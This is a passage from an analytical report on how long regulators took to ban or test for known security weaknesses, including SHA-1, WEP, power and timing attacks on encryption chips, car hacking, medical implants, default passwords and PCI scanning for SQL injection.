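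The public web took longer. Websites prove their identity with certificates signed by a certificate authority, and many of those signatures used SHA-1. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that its software would stop accepting such certificates in 2017, and Google and Mozilla made similar plans in 2014. The authorities stopped issuing them at the start of 2016, and the main browsers rejected the remaining ones between January and May 2017. Browsers enforced the deadline without auditors, by showing a full-page warning to visitors of any site that missed it.

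On 23 February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. This was the first public SHA-1 collision, and it took about nine quintillion computations. Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates only weeks earlier. However, forging a certificate by this method requires an authority that still signs with SHA-1, and authorities had stopped doing so more than a year before the collision. Ending the signing had taken almost eleven years from the 2005 announcement.

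In December 2022, NIST set the current deadline, saying that agencies should phase out SHA-1 entirely by 31 December 2030. If that date holds, the binding lag for the complete ban will be 25.9 years. The ban is not yet in force, so the case is censored for now at nearly 22 years. Most remaining uses, such as checking old signatures or authenticating messages with a shared key, don't depend on collisions being hard to find, so this lag is a much weaker measure of danger than the one for new signatures.

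PCI DSS shows the same distinction on a small scale. Version 1.0, released two months before the collision attack, named SHA-1 as an acceptable way to make stored card numbers unreadable. Version 1.1 required only "strong one-way hash functions" and left merchants to decide whether SHA-1 qualified. A collision doesn't help a thief recover a card number from its hash, so the attack gave the Council little reason to ban SHA-1 outright.

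### The cost of replacing what is already installed

| Method withdrawn | Recognition date | Ban written | Final deadline | Writing lag | From ban to deadline | Binding lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEP in card networks | August 2001 | October 2008 | June 2010 | 7.2 years | 1.7 years | 8.9 years |
| SSL 3.0, from POODLE | October 2014 | April 2015 | June 2018 | 0.5 years | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
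| TLS 1.0, from BEAST | September 2011 | April 2015 | June 2018 | 3.6 years | 3.2 years | 6.8 years |
| SHA-1 for new federal signatures | February 2005 | March 2006 | December 2013 | 1.1 years | 7.8 years | 8.9 years |

After POODLE and the SHA-1 attack, writing the ban took months or about a year, but replacing what was in use took far longer. Both original deadlines proved too early, by two and three years. The ban on WEP took seven years to write, and its deadline was not postponed. Old equipment probably delayed that ban too, but before it was written. The 2004 standard allowed WEP even though its weakness was already known, as the standard's instruction never to rely exclusively on WEP shows.

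Encryption is slow to replace because the devices at both ends have to support the same method. Richard Rushing of AirDefense, a company that sells wireless security, told American Banker that many large retailers had installed WPA but left WEP running to support one or two old checkout devices. He said a hacker could break WEP within five minutes, so those devices put the rest of the network at risk. AirDefense's survey of 3,045 shops in late 2007 found that about a quarter of the wireless access points had no encryption, and that about a quarter of the rest used WEP. Wi-Fi Net News pointed out that manufacturers also kept including WEP as a standard feature long after WPA was widely available.

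People disagreed about how much replacing WEP would cost. The IAPP (2008), an association of privacy professionals, warned that converting could be quite costly for many companies. Russo told American Banker that replacement was "not a big investment" but took time. In *Q&A* (Hines, 2008), he acknowledged that companies that had invested heavily in WEP were worried about the expense, and said the Council was trying to make the change as easy as possible for them.

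TJX's conversion suggests roughly how long a large retailer needs to replace WEP. The company began converting to WPA in October 2005 and finished in all its stores by September 2007. That took just under two years, close to the 21 months that the Council allowed between the ban and the final deadline. Replacement therefore accounts for about two of WEP's nine years. If the Council had included the same 21-month timetable in version 1.1 in September 2006, WEP would have disappeared from card networks by the middle of 2008.

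Because WEP had been permitted, merchants also had more equipment to replace later. Dave Hogan of the National Retail Federation, which represents American retailers, complained that WEP had been acceptable in early 2005, "so all these companies went out and installed WEP". WPA had been on sale for more than a year by then. If the 2004 standard had banned new WEP networks, merchants with existing ones would have paid nothing extra, and later buyers would not have had to pay twice. The Council instead allowed new WEP installations until March 2009. When it phased out SSL, it treated new and existing systems differently from the start. The April 2015 version of the standard barred new systems from relying on the old protocols and gave existing ones until a deadline to stop.

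## Why have power and timing attacks on encryption chips taken decades?

WEP, SSL 3.0 and SHA-1 were flawed in their design, so an auditor could find the problem by checking which method a product used. Power and timing attacks also work on encryption whose design is sound, because they exploit the physical behaviour of the device running it. Two chips running the same cipher can leak very different amounts of information, so somebody has to measure the chip to enforce a rule against these attacks. The US government's standard for encryption devices still has no approved way of measuring this leakage, 30 years after Paul Kocher published the first of the attacks.

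### How a chip gives away its key

To decrypt a message with RSA, a widely used encryption method, a chip raises a number to a secret power, called the key. It works through the key's binary digits one at a time. For every digit it squares its result so far, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by the original number. With the key 13, which is 1101 in binary, the chip performs square, multiply, square, multiply, square, square, multiply. Real keys have thousands of digits, but the digits determine the order of operations in the same way.

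Kocher, an American cryptographer, presented his timing attack at a conference in August 1996. The attack works because some multiplications take slightly longer than others, depending on the numbers involved. The attacker records how long the chip takes to process each of many known messages, then recovers the key one binary digit at a time. Suppose the attacker has the first twenty digits and guesses that the next is 1. A 1 makes the chip do an extra multiplication, and the attacker can work out for which messages it would be slow. Those messages take longer on average if the guess is right, but about as long as the others if the digit is 0, because the chip then skips the multiplication.

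Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun followed this with power analysis in August 1999. A chip's power consumption varies with the operation it is performing, and an oscilloscope on its power line can display the variation. In simple power analysis, squaring and multiplying look different on the screen, so the attacker reads the key from their order. Stan Kladko, who directed a testing laboratory at BKP Security Labs, said in Route Fifty's *Smart cards play it safe* that the discovery immediately compromised a number of smart cards. An attacker needed an oscilloscope, a card, a reader and about a week.

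Differential power analysis works even when the pattern is too faint to see. The attacker records the chip's power use during thousands of operations on known data, then tries each of the 256 possible values for one byte of the key. For each guess, the attacker predicts whether a certain bit inside the chip was 0 or 1 during each operation, sorts the recordings into two groups by that prediction, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the guess is wrong, the groups are more or less random and the difference is close to zero. If it is right, the difference spikes at the moment the chip handled that bit. A 16-byte key takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses this way, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for trying every key.

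Designers can hide the signal by adding electrical noise, skipping processor cycles at random or splitting up the calculation. These measures make the attack harder but not impossible. If the noise doubles, an attacker needs about four times as many measurements, and Kocher told Route Fifty that with enough samples "the noise is going to fall away". A standard that requires protection therefore has to state how many measurements a chip must withstand, and physics does not determine that number.

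### The federal standard, 2001 to 2026

NIST's standard FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, which are the chips, cards, boxes and programs that carry out encryption. American federal agencies must use modules that an accredited laboratory has tested and a government programme has validated. The standard has several security levels, with level 1 the least demanding. According to Saarinen, in *Applicability of ISO Standard Side-Channel Leakage Tests to NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography*, hardware modules also generally need to comply with the standard to be commercially viable.

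The second version, FIPS 140-2, came out in May 2001, only 21 months after the paper on power analysis. It mentioned the attack under the heading "other attacks" but did not require protection against it. Kladko said this was because there had not been enough time. Ray Snouffer, who managed the work at NIST, agreed that the attack had been fairly new, and gave a more general reason: "We only specify requirements where there is a test available."

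By 2007, Kladko thought a test was available. His laboratory had sent NIST a draft proposal and estimated that testing would take one or two person-weeks per product and cost $5,000 to $10,000, about a fifth of the price of a full evaluation. The equipment would cost a laboratory no more than $5,000. A laboratory that hopes to sell a test may well underestimate its price, but even double these amounts would not have been prohibitive. However, the proposed pass mark was low. A chip only had to protect its key against an attacker with a single power measurement, so the test would not have covered differential power analysis, which uses thousands of measurements.

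NIST had begun preparing the next version in September 2004 and planned to approve it by May 2006, but the first public draft did not appear until July 2007. The draft had five levels, with protection against timing attacks starting at level 3, against power analysis at level 4, and against electromagnetic attacks, which pick up similar signals with an antenna, at level 5. Several reviewers objected that this ranking made little technical sense, because electromagnetic attacks are not necessarily harder to resist than timing attacks.

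Cryptography Research, Kocher's company, wanted the standard to require protection against attacks that used fewer than 1,000 measurements at level 2, up to 50,000 at level 3 and more than 100,000 at level 4. NIST refused to cover level 2, where it assumed attackers would be unprepared, and left the numbers to an annex and to test instructions that it would write later. Cryptography Research sold test equipment and held patents on countermeasures, so it stood to gain from strict requirements. That gave other manufacturers a reason to prefer different numbers, though it doesn't make the company's numbers wrong.

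By the end of 2009, a second draft of the standard was forthcoming. Route Fifty's *New crypto standard to require protection against power analysis* reported that protecting a device was fairly straightforward, but specifying how much protection it needed was difficult. Even without the standard, manufacturers expected to ship about 4 billion products with protection against differential power analysis that year, mostly smart-card chips. Programmable chips used in sensitive communications typically had no such protection, and their makers became interested in it once they expected a federal requirement.

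The third version, FIPS 140-3, arrived almost 13 years behind schedule. The Secretary of Commerce approved it in March 2019 and it took effect that September, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. By then, NIST had dropped its own draft and adopted ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard from 2012 with four levels. FIPS 140-3 describes its requirements on "non-invasive" attacks, which leave the device intact, as its one major change. Manufacturers must document their protections against these attacks at levels 1 and 2, and laboratories must test them at levels 3 and 4, according to a summary in Saarinen's (2022) slides for chip designers.

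The tests themselves were to come from a separate list of approved metrics, in an annex to ISO/IEC 19790 that a national authority may replace. NIST replaced it in March 2020 with Special Publication 800-140F, Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2020), but the publication approved no metrics. Until the list contains some, item 12.A of NIST's guidance to laboratories places protections against non-invasive attacks under "mitigation of other attacks". The testing company atsec (2019) describes that heading, for all but the highest security level, as covering attacks with "no testable requirements" so far. FIPS 140-2 had put power analysis under much the same heading in 2001.

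Schaffer (2021) issued a revised draft of the list in August 2021, and public comment closed a month later. In January 2025 NIST added a note that it "continues to develop this publication". The change log in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which runs to 20 November 2026, contains no new guidance on non-invasive attacks and no change to item 12.A, so the list was evidently still empty in late 2026. According to Keyfactor, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to become historical on 21 September 2026. Agencies making new purchases therefore have to rely on FIPS 140-3, although laboratories do not yet test its main innovation.

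| | Timing attacks | Power analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition date | August 1996 | August 1999 |
| Writing lag, to FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 | 22.6 years | 19.6 years |
| Binding lag | more than 30 years | more than 27 years |
| Testing lag | more than 30 years | more than 27 years |

The binding lag and the testing lag are both censored, meaning that neither has ended yet. One could end the binding lag in September 2019, when FIPS 140-3 took effect, but the standard's requirement on power and timing attacks at levels 3 and 4 refers to an empty list, so no manufacturer can fail to meet it.

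The missing test explains only part of the delay in writing the standard. All the other changes in FIPS 140-3 were also late, including many unrelated to power analysis, and if Kladko was right, a basic test was available from 2007. The delay since March 2020 is different, because the rest of the standard has been in use while the list has stayed empty. The programme can also act quickly. On 13 August 2024, it added self-test requirements for NIST's first three main standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers, the same day NIST published them. In these self-tests, a module typically runs the algorithm on a fixed input and compares the result with the known correct answer, so nobody has to decide how close the answer must be.

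### A test with a pass mark

An international test for leakage existed before FIPS 140-3. ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2016), sets out test methods for levels 3 and 4 of ISO/IEC 19790. Saarinen expected NIST to adopt ISO/IEC 17825.

The main power test looks for any statistical trace of the key and does not require the laboratory to recover it. The laboratory records the chip's power use in two groups of operations. In group A, for example, part of the secret key stays fixed, and in group B it varies at random. If the chip leaks nothing about the key, the two groups should look alike. At every instant of the recordings the laboratory calculates

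*T* = (*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>A</sub>²/*N*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>²/*N*<sub>B</sub>)

where *m* is a group's average power use at that instant, *s* its standard deviation and *N* the number of recordings. *T* is the difference between the averages, measured against the difference that noise alone would produce. If *T* goes beyond a set threshold in either direction at any instant, the chip fails.

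In the timing test, which is similar, the laboratory varies the key while keeping the message fixed, then varies the message while keeping the key fixed. The chip fails if the calculation time depends on either. Failing a chip on simple power analysis requires more evidence, because the laboratory must show that the order of operations reveals the key.

The 2016 edition fixed the number of recordings at 10,000 for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4, with a threshold of 4.5 for both. Saarinen, citing a 2019 critique by Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald, calls this statistically flawed because it ignores how many comparisons the laboratory makes. The laboratory makes one comparison for each instant in a recording, so a chip is more likely to fail by chance when the recording is longer. A single comparison exceeds 4.5 by chance about seven times in a million, but with 100,000 comparisons, a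 chip that leaked nothing would fail about half the time if the comparisons were independent.

The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), updated the methods. In the working draft that Saarinen describes, the smallest leak the test should detect is 0.04 for level 3 and 0.01 for level 4, measured as the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the measurements. The laboratory calculates the number of recordings and the threshold from this minimum leak size and the error rates it will accept, with a correction for multiple comparisons. Since the number of recordings grows with the inverse square of the leak size, level 4 needs about sixteen times as many as level 3 at the same error rates.

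Even with better statistics, a chip that passes may still be unsafe. ISO/IEC rates the assurance from its own method as "low to medium" because the laboratory sees only what goes into and comes out of the device. An attacker with more recordings or better equipment may still succeed. The required tests cover only the more basic kinds of attack, and only leaks during the encryption itself, so they would miss a key that leaks while moving between parts of the chip. A device also passes if it limits repeated operations so strictly that the laboratory cannot finish the test, which is fair if real attackers face the same limit. Saarinen's main criticism is that the tests "do not really measure the cost of an attack", which a buyer would want to know.

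A chip that protects its secrets can also fail the test. In many of the new quantum-resistant methods, the private key contains parts that anyone can derive from public information. If the laboratory compares a fixed key with random ones, it may detect those harmless parts and fail the chip. Saarinen, who works for a company that sells quantum-resistant encryption, proposes special test keys that differ only in their secret parts, and wants laboratories to share a standard procedure for making them. Somebody has to redesign the inputs for each new family of algorithms, even though ISO/IEC describes its approach as "push-button".

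NIST therefore had defensible reasons not to adopt the 2016 edition when it published its list in 2020. The case for waiting weakened when the second edition appeared in January 2024, though the switch to new algorithms still gives NIST some reason to hesitate.

### Laboratories that attack the chip

Smart cards had a different route to testing through the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. A manufacturer states which threats its product resists, often by adopting a protection profile, which is a shared list for that type of product. A licensed laboratory examines the design and then tries to break the product. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate.

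For smart cards, the laboratory scores each successful attack by what it required, including time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and the number of sample cards. The score is low if a student could carry out the attack in an afternoon and high if it takes a team of specialists several months. The manufacturer chooses an assurance level, and the product fails if any successful attack has a score that the level is supposed to rule out.

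The scheme listed power analysis as a threat by July 2001 at the latest. That month's Smartcard IC Platform Protection Profile lists leakage through power consumption and processing time, and gives differential power analysis as an example. Four chip manufacturers wrote the profile, and Germany's information security agency certified it. It came out less than two years after the 1999 paper and about two months after FIPS 140-2 mentioned the same attack. To get a certificate under the profile, a chip maker had to let a laboratory try the attack, which FIPS 140-2 did not require.

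The profile applied only to manufacturers that sought a certificate, usually because their customers insisted on one. But it shows that laboratories could test for power analysis about 25 years ago, so the technical difficulty of testing cannot explain why the federal list is still empty.

The Common Criteria could start early because its laboratories did not need to agree in advance on how many recordings a chip must withstand. A team could use as many recordings as its time allowed. If it recovered the key, the number of recordings counted towards the time and effort in the score. Laboratories could score a new attack with the same table, without a new statistical threshold, and the certification body could question their judgement in each case.

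Evaluations that rely on experts' judgement in attacking a chip are expensive, and their results depend on who carries them out. Skilled teams can also miss flaws, as they did with EUCLEAK, a timing flaw in certified chips that became public in 2024. There is good reason for a federal programme that accepts reports from many competing laboratories to use a procedure that gives the same verdict in all of them, because manufacturers could otherwise take their chips to the most lenient one. Saarinen warns that a result from the ISO/IEC test is not comparable with a Common Criteria attack rating, so NIST could not simply have substituted one for the other.

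NIST could name power analysis in 2001 without settling these questions because a mention under "other attacks" cost manufacturers nothing. A uniform test needs a pass mark, and that mark determines which existing chips fail. Reviewers of the 2007 draft had already proposed incompatible pass marks. Snouffer's rule was to write requirements only where a test existed, so their disagreement was enough to hold up the requirement. FIPS 140-3 abandoned the rule and set the requirement before the test, which moved the delay from the standard to its list of tests.

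## How long did it take when a regulator first needed new powers?

The card companies could add a clause on SQL injection to their contracts as soon as they agreed on the wording. Cars, medical devices and household gadgets had no binding cybersecurity rules when researchers first showed how to hijack them. Somebody had to write the rules, and in some cases a legislature first had to give a regulator the power to enforce them.

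### Cars

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control the engine, brakes, locks and radio and exchange messages over an internal network. In May 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and colleagues in San Diego presented a study of one such car, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, at a conference. They connected to the car's network and overrode its controls, and could, for instance, apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did.

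Critics replied that an attacker who can plug into a car can also cut its brake lines. The same team called this objection justifiable and answered it a year later in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues took control of a car without touching it, through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, a doctored song file, Bluetooth and the car's built-in phone connection.

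The best recognition date is May 2010, because an engineer could have used the first paper to start designing a safer internal network. Readers who agree with the critics can use August 2011 instead and subtract 1.2 years from the lags below.

In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, received their report on 20 July, according to its file *ODI Resume* (2015). The phone company blocked the route into the cars on 22 July, and the next day Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The file lists no complaints, crashes or injuries.

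No American vehicle standard mentioned hacking at the time. The recall relied on a general duty to repair safety defects, and it took three days. But it covered one manufacturer's radios, and it didn't oblige anyone to design the next car differently. (The regulator did plan to ask the radio's supplier whether other vehicles used similar units.)

The first binding rule came from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical requirements for parts such as brakes and headlamps. The forum set up a task force on cyber security in late 2016 and adopted a non-binding guideline in March 2017, according to Guichard. The binding text, UN Regulation No. 155, is dated 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). GlobalAutoRegs lists the vote as 42 in favour and none against, with one abstention.

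*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to assess a list of threats, protect their vehicles against the risks they find and test whether the protection works. The list includes malicious messages on the internal network and attacks through phone connections, short-range radio and the diagnostic port, so it covers what the researchers did in both experiments.

The European Union set its deadlines before the UN text existed. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) originally gave dates for "protection of vehicle against cyberattacks" but no technical rule. The Commission added the reference to UN Regulation No. 155 only in June 2022, though by then manufacturers had been able to read the UN text for two years. From 6 July 2022, national authorities had to refuse approval to any new type of vehicle that didn't comply. From 7 July 2024, they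 also had to refuse to register non-compliant new vehicles of types already on sale.

The writing lag is therefore 10.1 years. The binding lag is 12.1 years for new vehicle types and 14.1 years for all new vehicles. The 14.1-year figure is the better measure, because until July 2024 Europeans could still buy a new car of a type that had never been checked for cybersecurity.

Even the 2024 deadline is slightly less strict for older designs. Manufacturers normally need a certificate for the system they use to manage security during development. If a type was first approved before July 2024 and could not have been developed under such a system, the manufacturer only has to show that it "adequately considered" security during development.

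The United States applies its own vehicle standards instead of the UN's, according to Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant*. None of the US standards covered hacking when the second European deadline passed, so the American writing lag was already more than 14 years.

### Medical devices

An implantable defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio instead of operating. In May 2008 Daniel Halperin, Kevin Fu, Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues reported that the model they tested carried out radio commands without checking who had sent them. In a laboratory, they read patient data and changed the treatment settings from a few centimetres away. Kohno later worked on both car studies.

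Manufacturers need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell such a device. In October 2014 the FDA issued guidance on what applications should contain about cybersecurity, and in December 2016 it added guidance on devices already on the market. Both documents were recommendations. The FDA could still ask about security under its general duty to check that devices are safe and effective, but no law required a manufacturer to submit a security plan.

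In April 2018 the agency announced that it would consider asking Congress for such powers. Congress granted them in a spending law signed on 29 December 2022. Under the new section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an application for a device that can connect to the internet must include a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale. The manufacturer must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security.

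FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives 29 March 2023 as the date from which manufacturers had to submit this information. The FDA (2023) announced that before 1 October 2023 it would generally not refuse applications solely because they lacked it. The writing lag is 14.6 years. The binding lag is 14.9 years to the legal date in March, or 15.4 years to the October date.

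The count can reasonably end with Section 524B because the law requires specific documents and the FDA can refuse an application that lacks them. The guidance that replaced the 2014 document also recommends ways for manufacturers to authenticate commands. A strict reader could still object that Section 524B resembles a general duty, since it doesn't name forged radio commands or any other attack. If the section didn't count, the case would still be open after more than 18 years.

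### Default passwords

Many manufacturers used to ship every unit of a product with the same username and password, and many owners never changed them. Mirai, a program that appeared in August 2016, tried about sixty of these factory logins on cameras, video recorders and home routers across the internet. Each device it hijacked then searched for others to hijack. That October, an attack from devices running Mirai overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

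The lags below start on 30 September 2016, when Mirai's author published its code. This date is generous to the rule-makers, because in March 2013 an anonymous researcher had already described using factory logins to take over about 420,000 devices for a survey of the internet. Counting from then would add three and a half years to every lag.

California acted first, with a law that its governor signed on 28 September 2018 and that took effect on 1 January 2020. The writing lag was 2.0 years and the binding lag was 3.3 years. The law requires "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets this requirement if every unit has a different password or if the owner must choose a new login before first use.

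In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice with thirteen guidelines, the first of which was not to use default passwords. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a specification in February 2019 and into a voluntary standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament passed an enabling act in December 2022. A minister signed the regulations containing the password rule on 14 September 2023, and they took effect on 29 April 2024. The British writing lag is 7.0 years and the binding lag is 7.6 years.

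The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product with software in it. It was signed on 23 October 2024, according to EU Monitor, and the European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets the main deadline at 11 December 2027. The act requires secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, which in practice rules out a shared factory password. Its writing lag is 8.1 years. Its binding lag will be 11.2 years if the deadline holds, but for now it is censored at just over ten years.

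The EU regulated wireless products somewhat sooner. Since 1 August 2025, an extension of its older law on radio equipment has required makers of internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and personal data. Using that as the end date would cut the European binding lag to 8.8 years for Wi-Fi cameras and routers. But this requirement is general and doesn't cover a video recorder that connects only by cable.

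### How much of the wait came from missing legal power?

The wait in each case has three parts. The first runs from the recognition date to the first guidance or voluntary standard, which for cars was a January 2016 guidebook from the engineering association SAE. The second runs from that guidance to the binding text, and the third is the transition from the binding text to the compliance deadline. Figures are in years, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

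| Case | Before any guidance | From guidance to binding text | Transition | Writing lag | Binding lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, EU (all new vehicles) | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| Medical devices, US | 6.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Default passwords, California | – | 2.0 (no separate guidance) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Default passwords, UK | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Default passwords, EU (Cyber Resilience Act) | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 11.2 (planned) |

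A lack of legal power caused the most delay in the medical case. The FDA had written down what it wanted from manufacturers by 2014, but it waited more than eight years for the authority to require it. SC Magazine's *FDA will refuse new medical devices for cybersecurity reasons on Oct 1* calls these powers "long desired" and reports that earlier legislation had left them out. Congress was responsible for only part of the delay, since the FDA took three and a half of those years to publicly raise the idea of new powers.

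Car regulators mainly lacked a written cybersecurity rule. The UN forum already wrote binding rules for vehicles, and European authorities already refused approval to cars that failed them. But the forum set up its task force six and a half years after the first experiment and more than a year after the Jeep recall. The task force then took about three and a half years to produce a regulation. The EU's law was ready before the UN regulation, so it added no delay.

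Legislatures acted fairly quickly once a bill was introduced. Congress took about nine months from the introduction of the bill on which section 524B was based, the British Parliament took about a year, and California's legislature took nineteen months. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), and the Act passed just over two years later. Most of the wait for new powers therefore came before a bill was introduced. In Britain, for instance, the government took three years to consult and draft after publishing its code.

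California saved time by skipping the guidance stage, which it could do because the remedy for default passwords fits into two sentences that a legislator can write without a technical committee. Nobody could have written a rule for cars' internal networks that way.

The transition periods differ even more than the drafting times. The FDA's was short partly because the new law applied only to new applications, and manufacturers had been able to read what the agency wanted since 2014. Car makers may need years to redesign a vehicle's electronics. That makes their transition period of two years for new vehicle types and four for all new vehicles easier to defend than the six years that passed before anyone wrote guidance.

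### The products already in use

None of these deadlines protects people who already own a vulnerable product. Regulators apply their rules at approval or sale because a manufacturer that needs permission to sell a product will redesign it to get that permission. The owner of a 2015 car has broken no rule and usually couldn't fix the car, and the company that made a cheap camera may no longer exist.

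The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act exempts products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 from its security requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date (*Article 69 Transitional provisions*, 2024). Manufacturers must still report actively exploited flaws in these older products.

The gap is wider for American medical devices, because section 524B covers only new applications to the FDA. A manufacturer can keep selling new units of a model cleared years ago without meeting it, until a change to the model requires a new application. European car makers have not been able to do this since July 2024, though older designs get easier terms.

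Cars last a long time, so many old ones stay on the road after a rule for new cars takes effect. A 2015 blog post about the first car study, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, put the average age of cars on the road at 7.8 years in Britain and 11.5 in the United States. If cars sold at a steady rate and all lasted 16 years, their average age would be eight, and half the cars on the road in July 2032 would predate the 2024 deadline. July 2032 is 22 years after researchers first took over a car's brakes. At the American average age, the share of older cars wouldn't fall to half until about 2036. The real figures will differ because owners don't scrap every car at the same age, but replacing old cars clearly adds most of a decade to the delay.

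Manufacturers can repair products already in use if someone requires them to. For the Jeep recall, Fiat Chrysler mailed owners USB sticks with new software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that by October 2015 the company had dealt with 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles, or 38%. The share reached 68% in January 2016 and 98.6% in July 2017.

That success depended on conditions that most gadgets don't meet. Governments register cars, so the company could write to nearly every owner, but nobody keeps a register of people who own web cameras. New software was also enough to remove the flaw. But the recall left the cars' internal network unchanged, so an attacker who found another way into the radio might have been able to reach the brakes again.

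Repairing an implant carries its own risk. In August 2017, about 465,000 American patients had pacemakers that needed new software to close a security hole. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, which had a very small chance of stopping the device from working properly. Doctors had to weigh that chance against the risk of an attack that nobody had yet carried out on a patient.

Future owners should be somewhat better off, because manufacturers will remain responsible as new attacks appear. UN Regulation No. 155 requires them to keep monitoring vehicles after registration and to deal with new threats "within a reasonable timeframe". Section 524B likewise requires a plan for fixing flaws in devices after sale. These duties cover only products that were new when the rules took effect.

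### Did voluntary guidance protect people sooner?

A defender of the regulators could argue that the delays before rules became binding make the danger look greater than it was, because manufacturers had good advice years before they had to follow it. This argument is most plausible for medical devices, because the FDA both wrote the guidance and decided on applications. A company that ignored its recommendations risked awkward questions and a slower decision.

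Survey evidence suggests that about half of device makers followed the FDA's guidance on reducing security risks. In 2017, 51% said they did in a survey the Ponemon Institute ran for Synopsys, a company that sells security testing. Synopsys benefits from alarming results, while device makers have a reason to overstate their compliance, so the true share could be higher or lower. Hospitals had to manage the remaining risks, and SC Magazine reports that even the best-equipped hospitals could not fully manage the security of their devices.

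Guidance that nobody could enforce did worse. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, checked how many makers of connected consumer products gave the public a way to report security flaws, which was the second guideline in the British code. Fewer than 10% did in 2018, and about a fifth by 2021. This doesn't measure passwords directly, and some companies may have fixed their passwords without publishing a contact address. But publishing an address costs almost nothing, so if few companies did that, it's unlikely that many followed the more expensive guidelines.

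The best evidence for cars is that two manufacturers dropped older models at the 2024 deadline because adapting them to the new cybersecurity rules wasn't worth the cost. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU, and Volkswagen discontinued its small Up. These cars weren't necessarily easy to hack, since an old design can fail just because its development wasn't documented. But both had been on sale throughout eight years of industry guidance and still didn't meet the regulation.

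Voluntary guidance was more useful as a draft for the law. The British regulations have three security requirements, which correspond to the first three guidelines of the 2018 code. The third guideline was for manufacturers to keep their software updated, but the regulations only require them to state how long they will provide security updates, and let them choose the period.

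## Do audits find the problem once the rules name it?

A rule against a class of attack protects people only if organisations follow it, so somebody has to check whether they do. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) explains that smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pay a scanning company to examine their website over the internet every quarter. Only merchants with at least a million card transactions a year need an on-site audit. For most merchants, then, the scan was the only outside check for SQL injection.

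### From ten flaws to two

In July 2005, weeks after the first PCI DSS deadline, MasterCard told its approved scanning companies to detect all ten flaws on OWASP's list, which the standard had copied. It then began testing whether they could. In a letter to the companies on 23 March 2006, quoted by SC Media, MasterCard called their ability to find such flaws "in a passive, non-intrusive manner" inconsistent. It immediately reduced the requirement to two of the ten, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. SC Media complained that MasterCard had weakened the testing requirements when it could have changed the criteria for approving scanning companies.

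MasterCard had a reasonable technical excuse. To find SQL injection, a scanner has to submit altered input to every input box on a site, and on a live shop that input may reach the real database. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Technical and Operational Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASVs)* (2006) therefore banned tests that could damage a customer's systems or lock out its users. In custom software on a merchant's site, the only flaws it required scans to detect were SQL injection and cross-site scripting, so MasterCard's shorter list carried over into the joint programme.

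Price was probably another reason. erez (2006), in *Re*, a post on a mailing list for web security specialists, wrote that most companies charged less than $100 for a compliance check and relied on automatic tools. Having people do the work would make the price jump. (The post also recommended a company that did use people.)

Others on the list thought the concern was misplaced. Wright (2006, *RE*), who worked for an approved audit firm, pointed out that the change affected only the scans and that full audits still covered a merchant's code. But one of the audit steps he quoted was to confirm "that code reviews are occurring", which an auditor can do without learning whether the reviewers would recognise a SQL injection flaw. In the same exchange, Arian Evans of FishNet Security asked how an auditor with a checklist would know whether the people who had assessed a site knew what they were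 doing or had "just clicked 'scan'". Evans had seen at least two assessments worse than the output of a commercial scanner.

On paper, both attacks had a working test from September 2006, when the Council's rules required approved companies to look for them and let those companies fail a merchant over either one. The testing lag was therefore 7.7 years for SQL injection and 6.6 years for cross-site scripting. Counting from MasterCard's rule of July 2005 would shorten each lag by a little over a year.

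### Six scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

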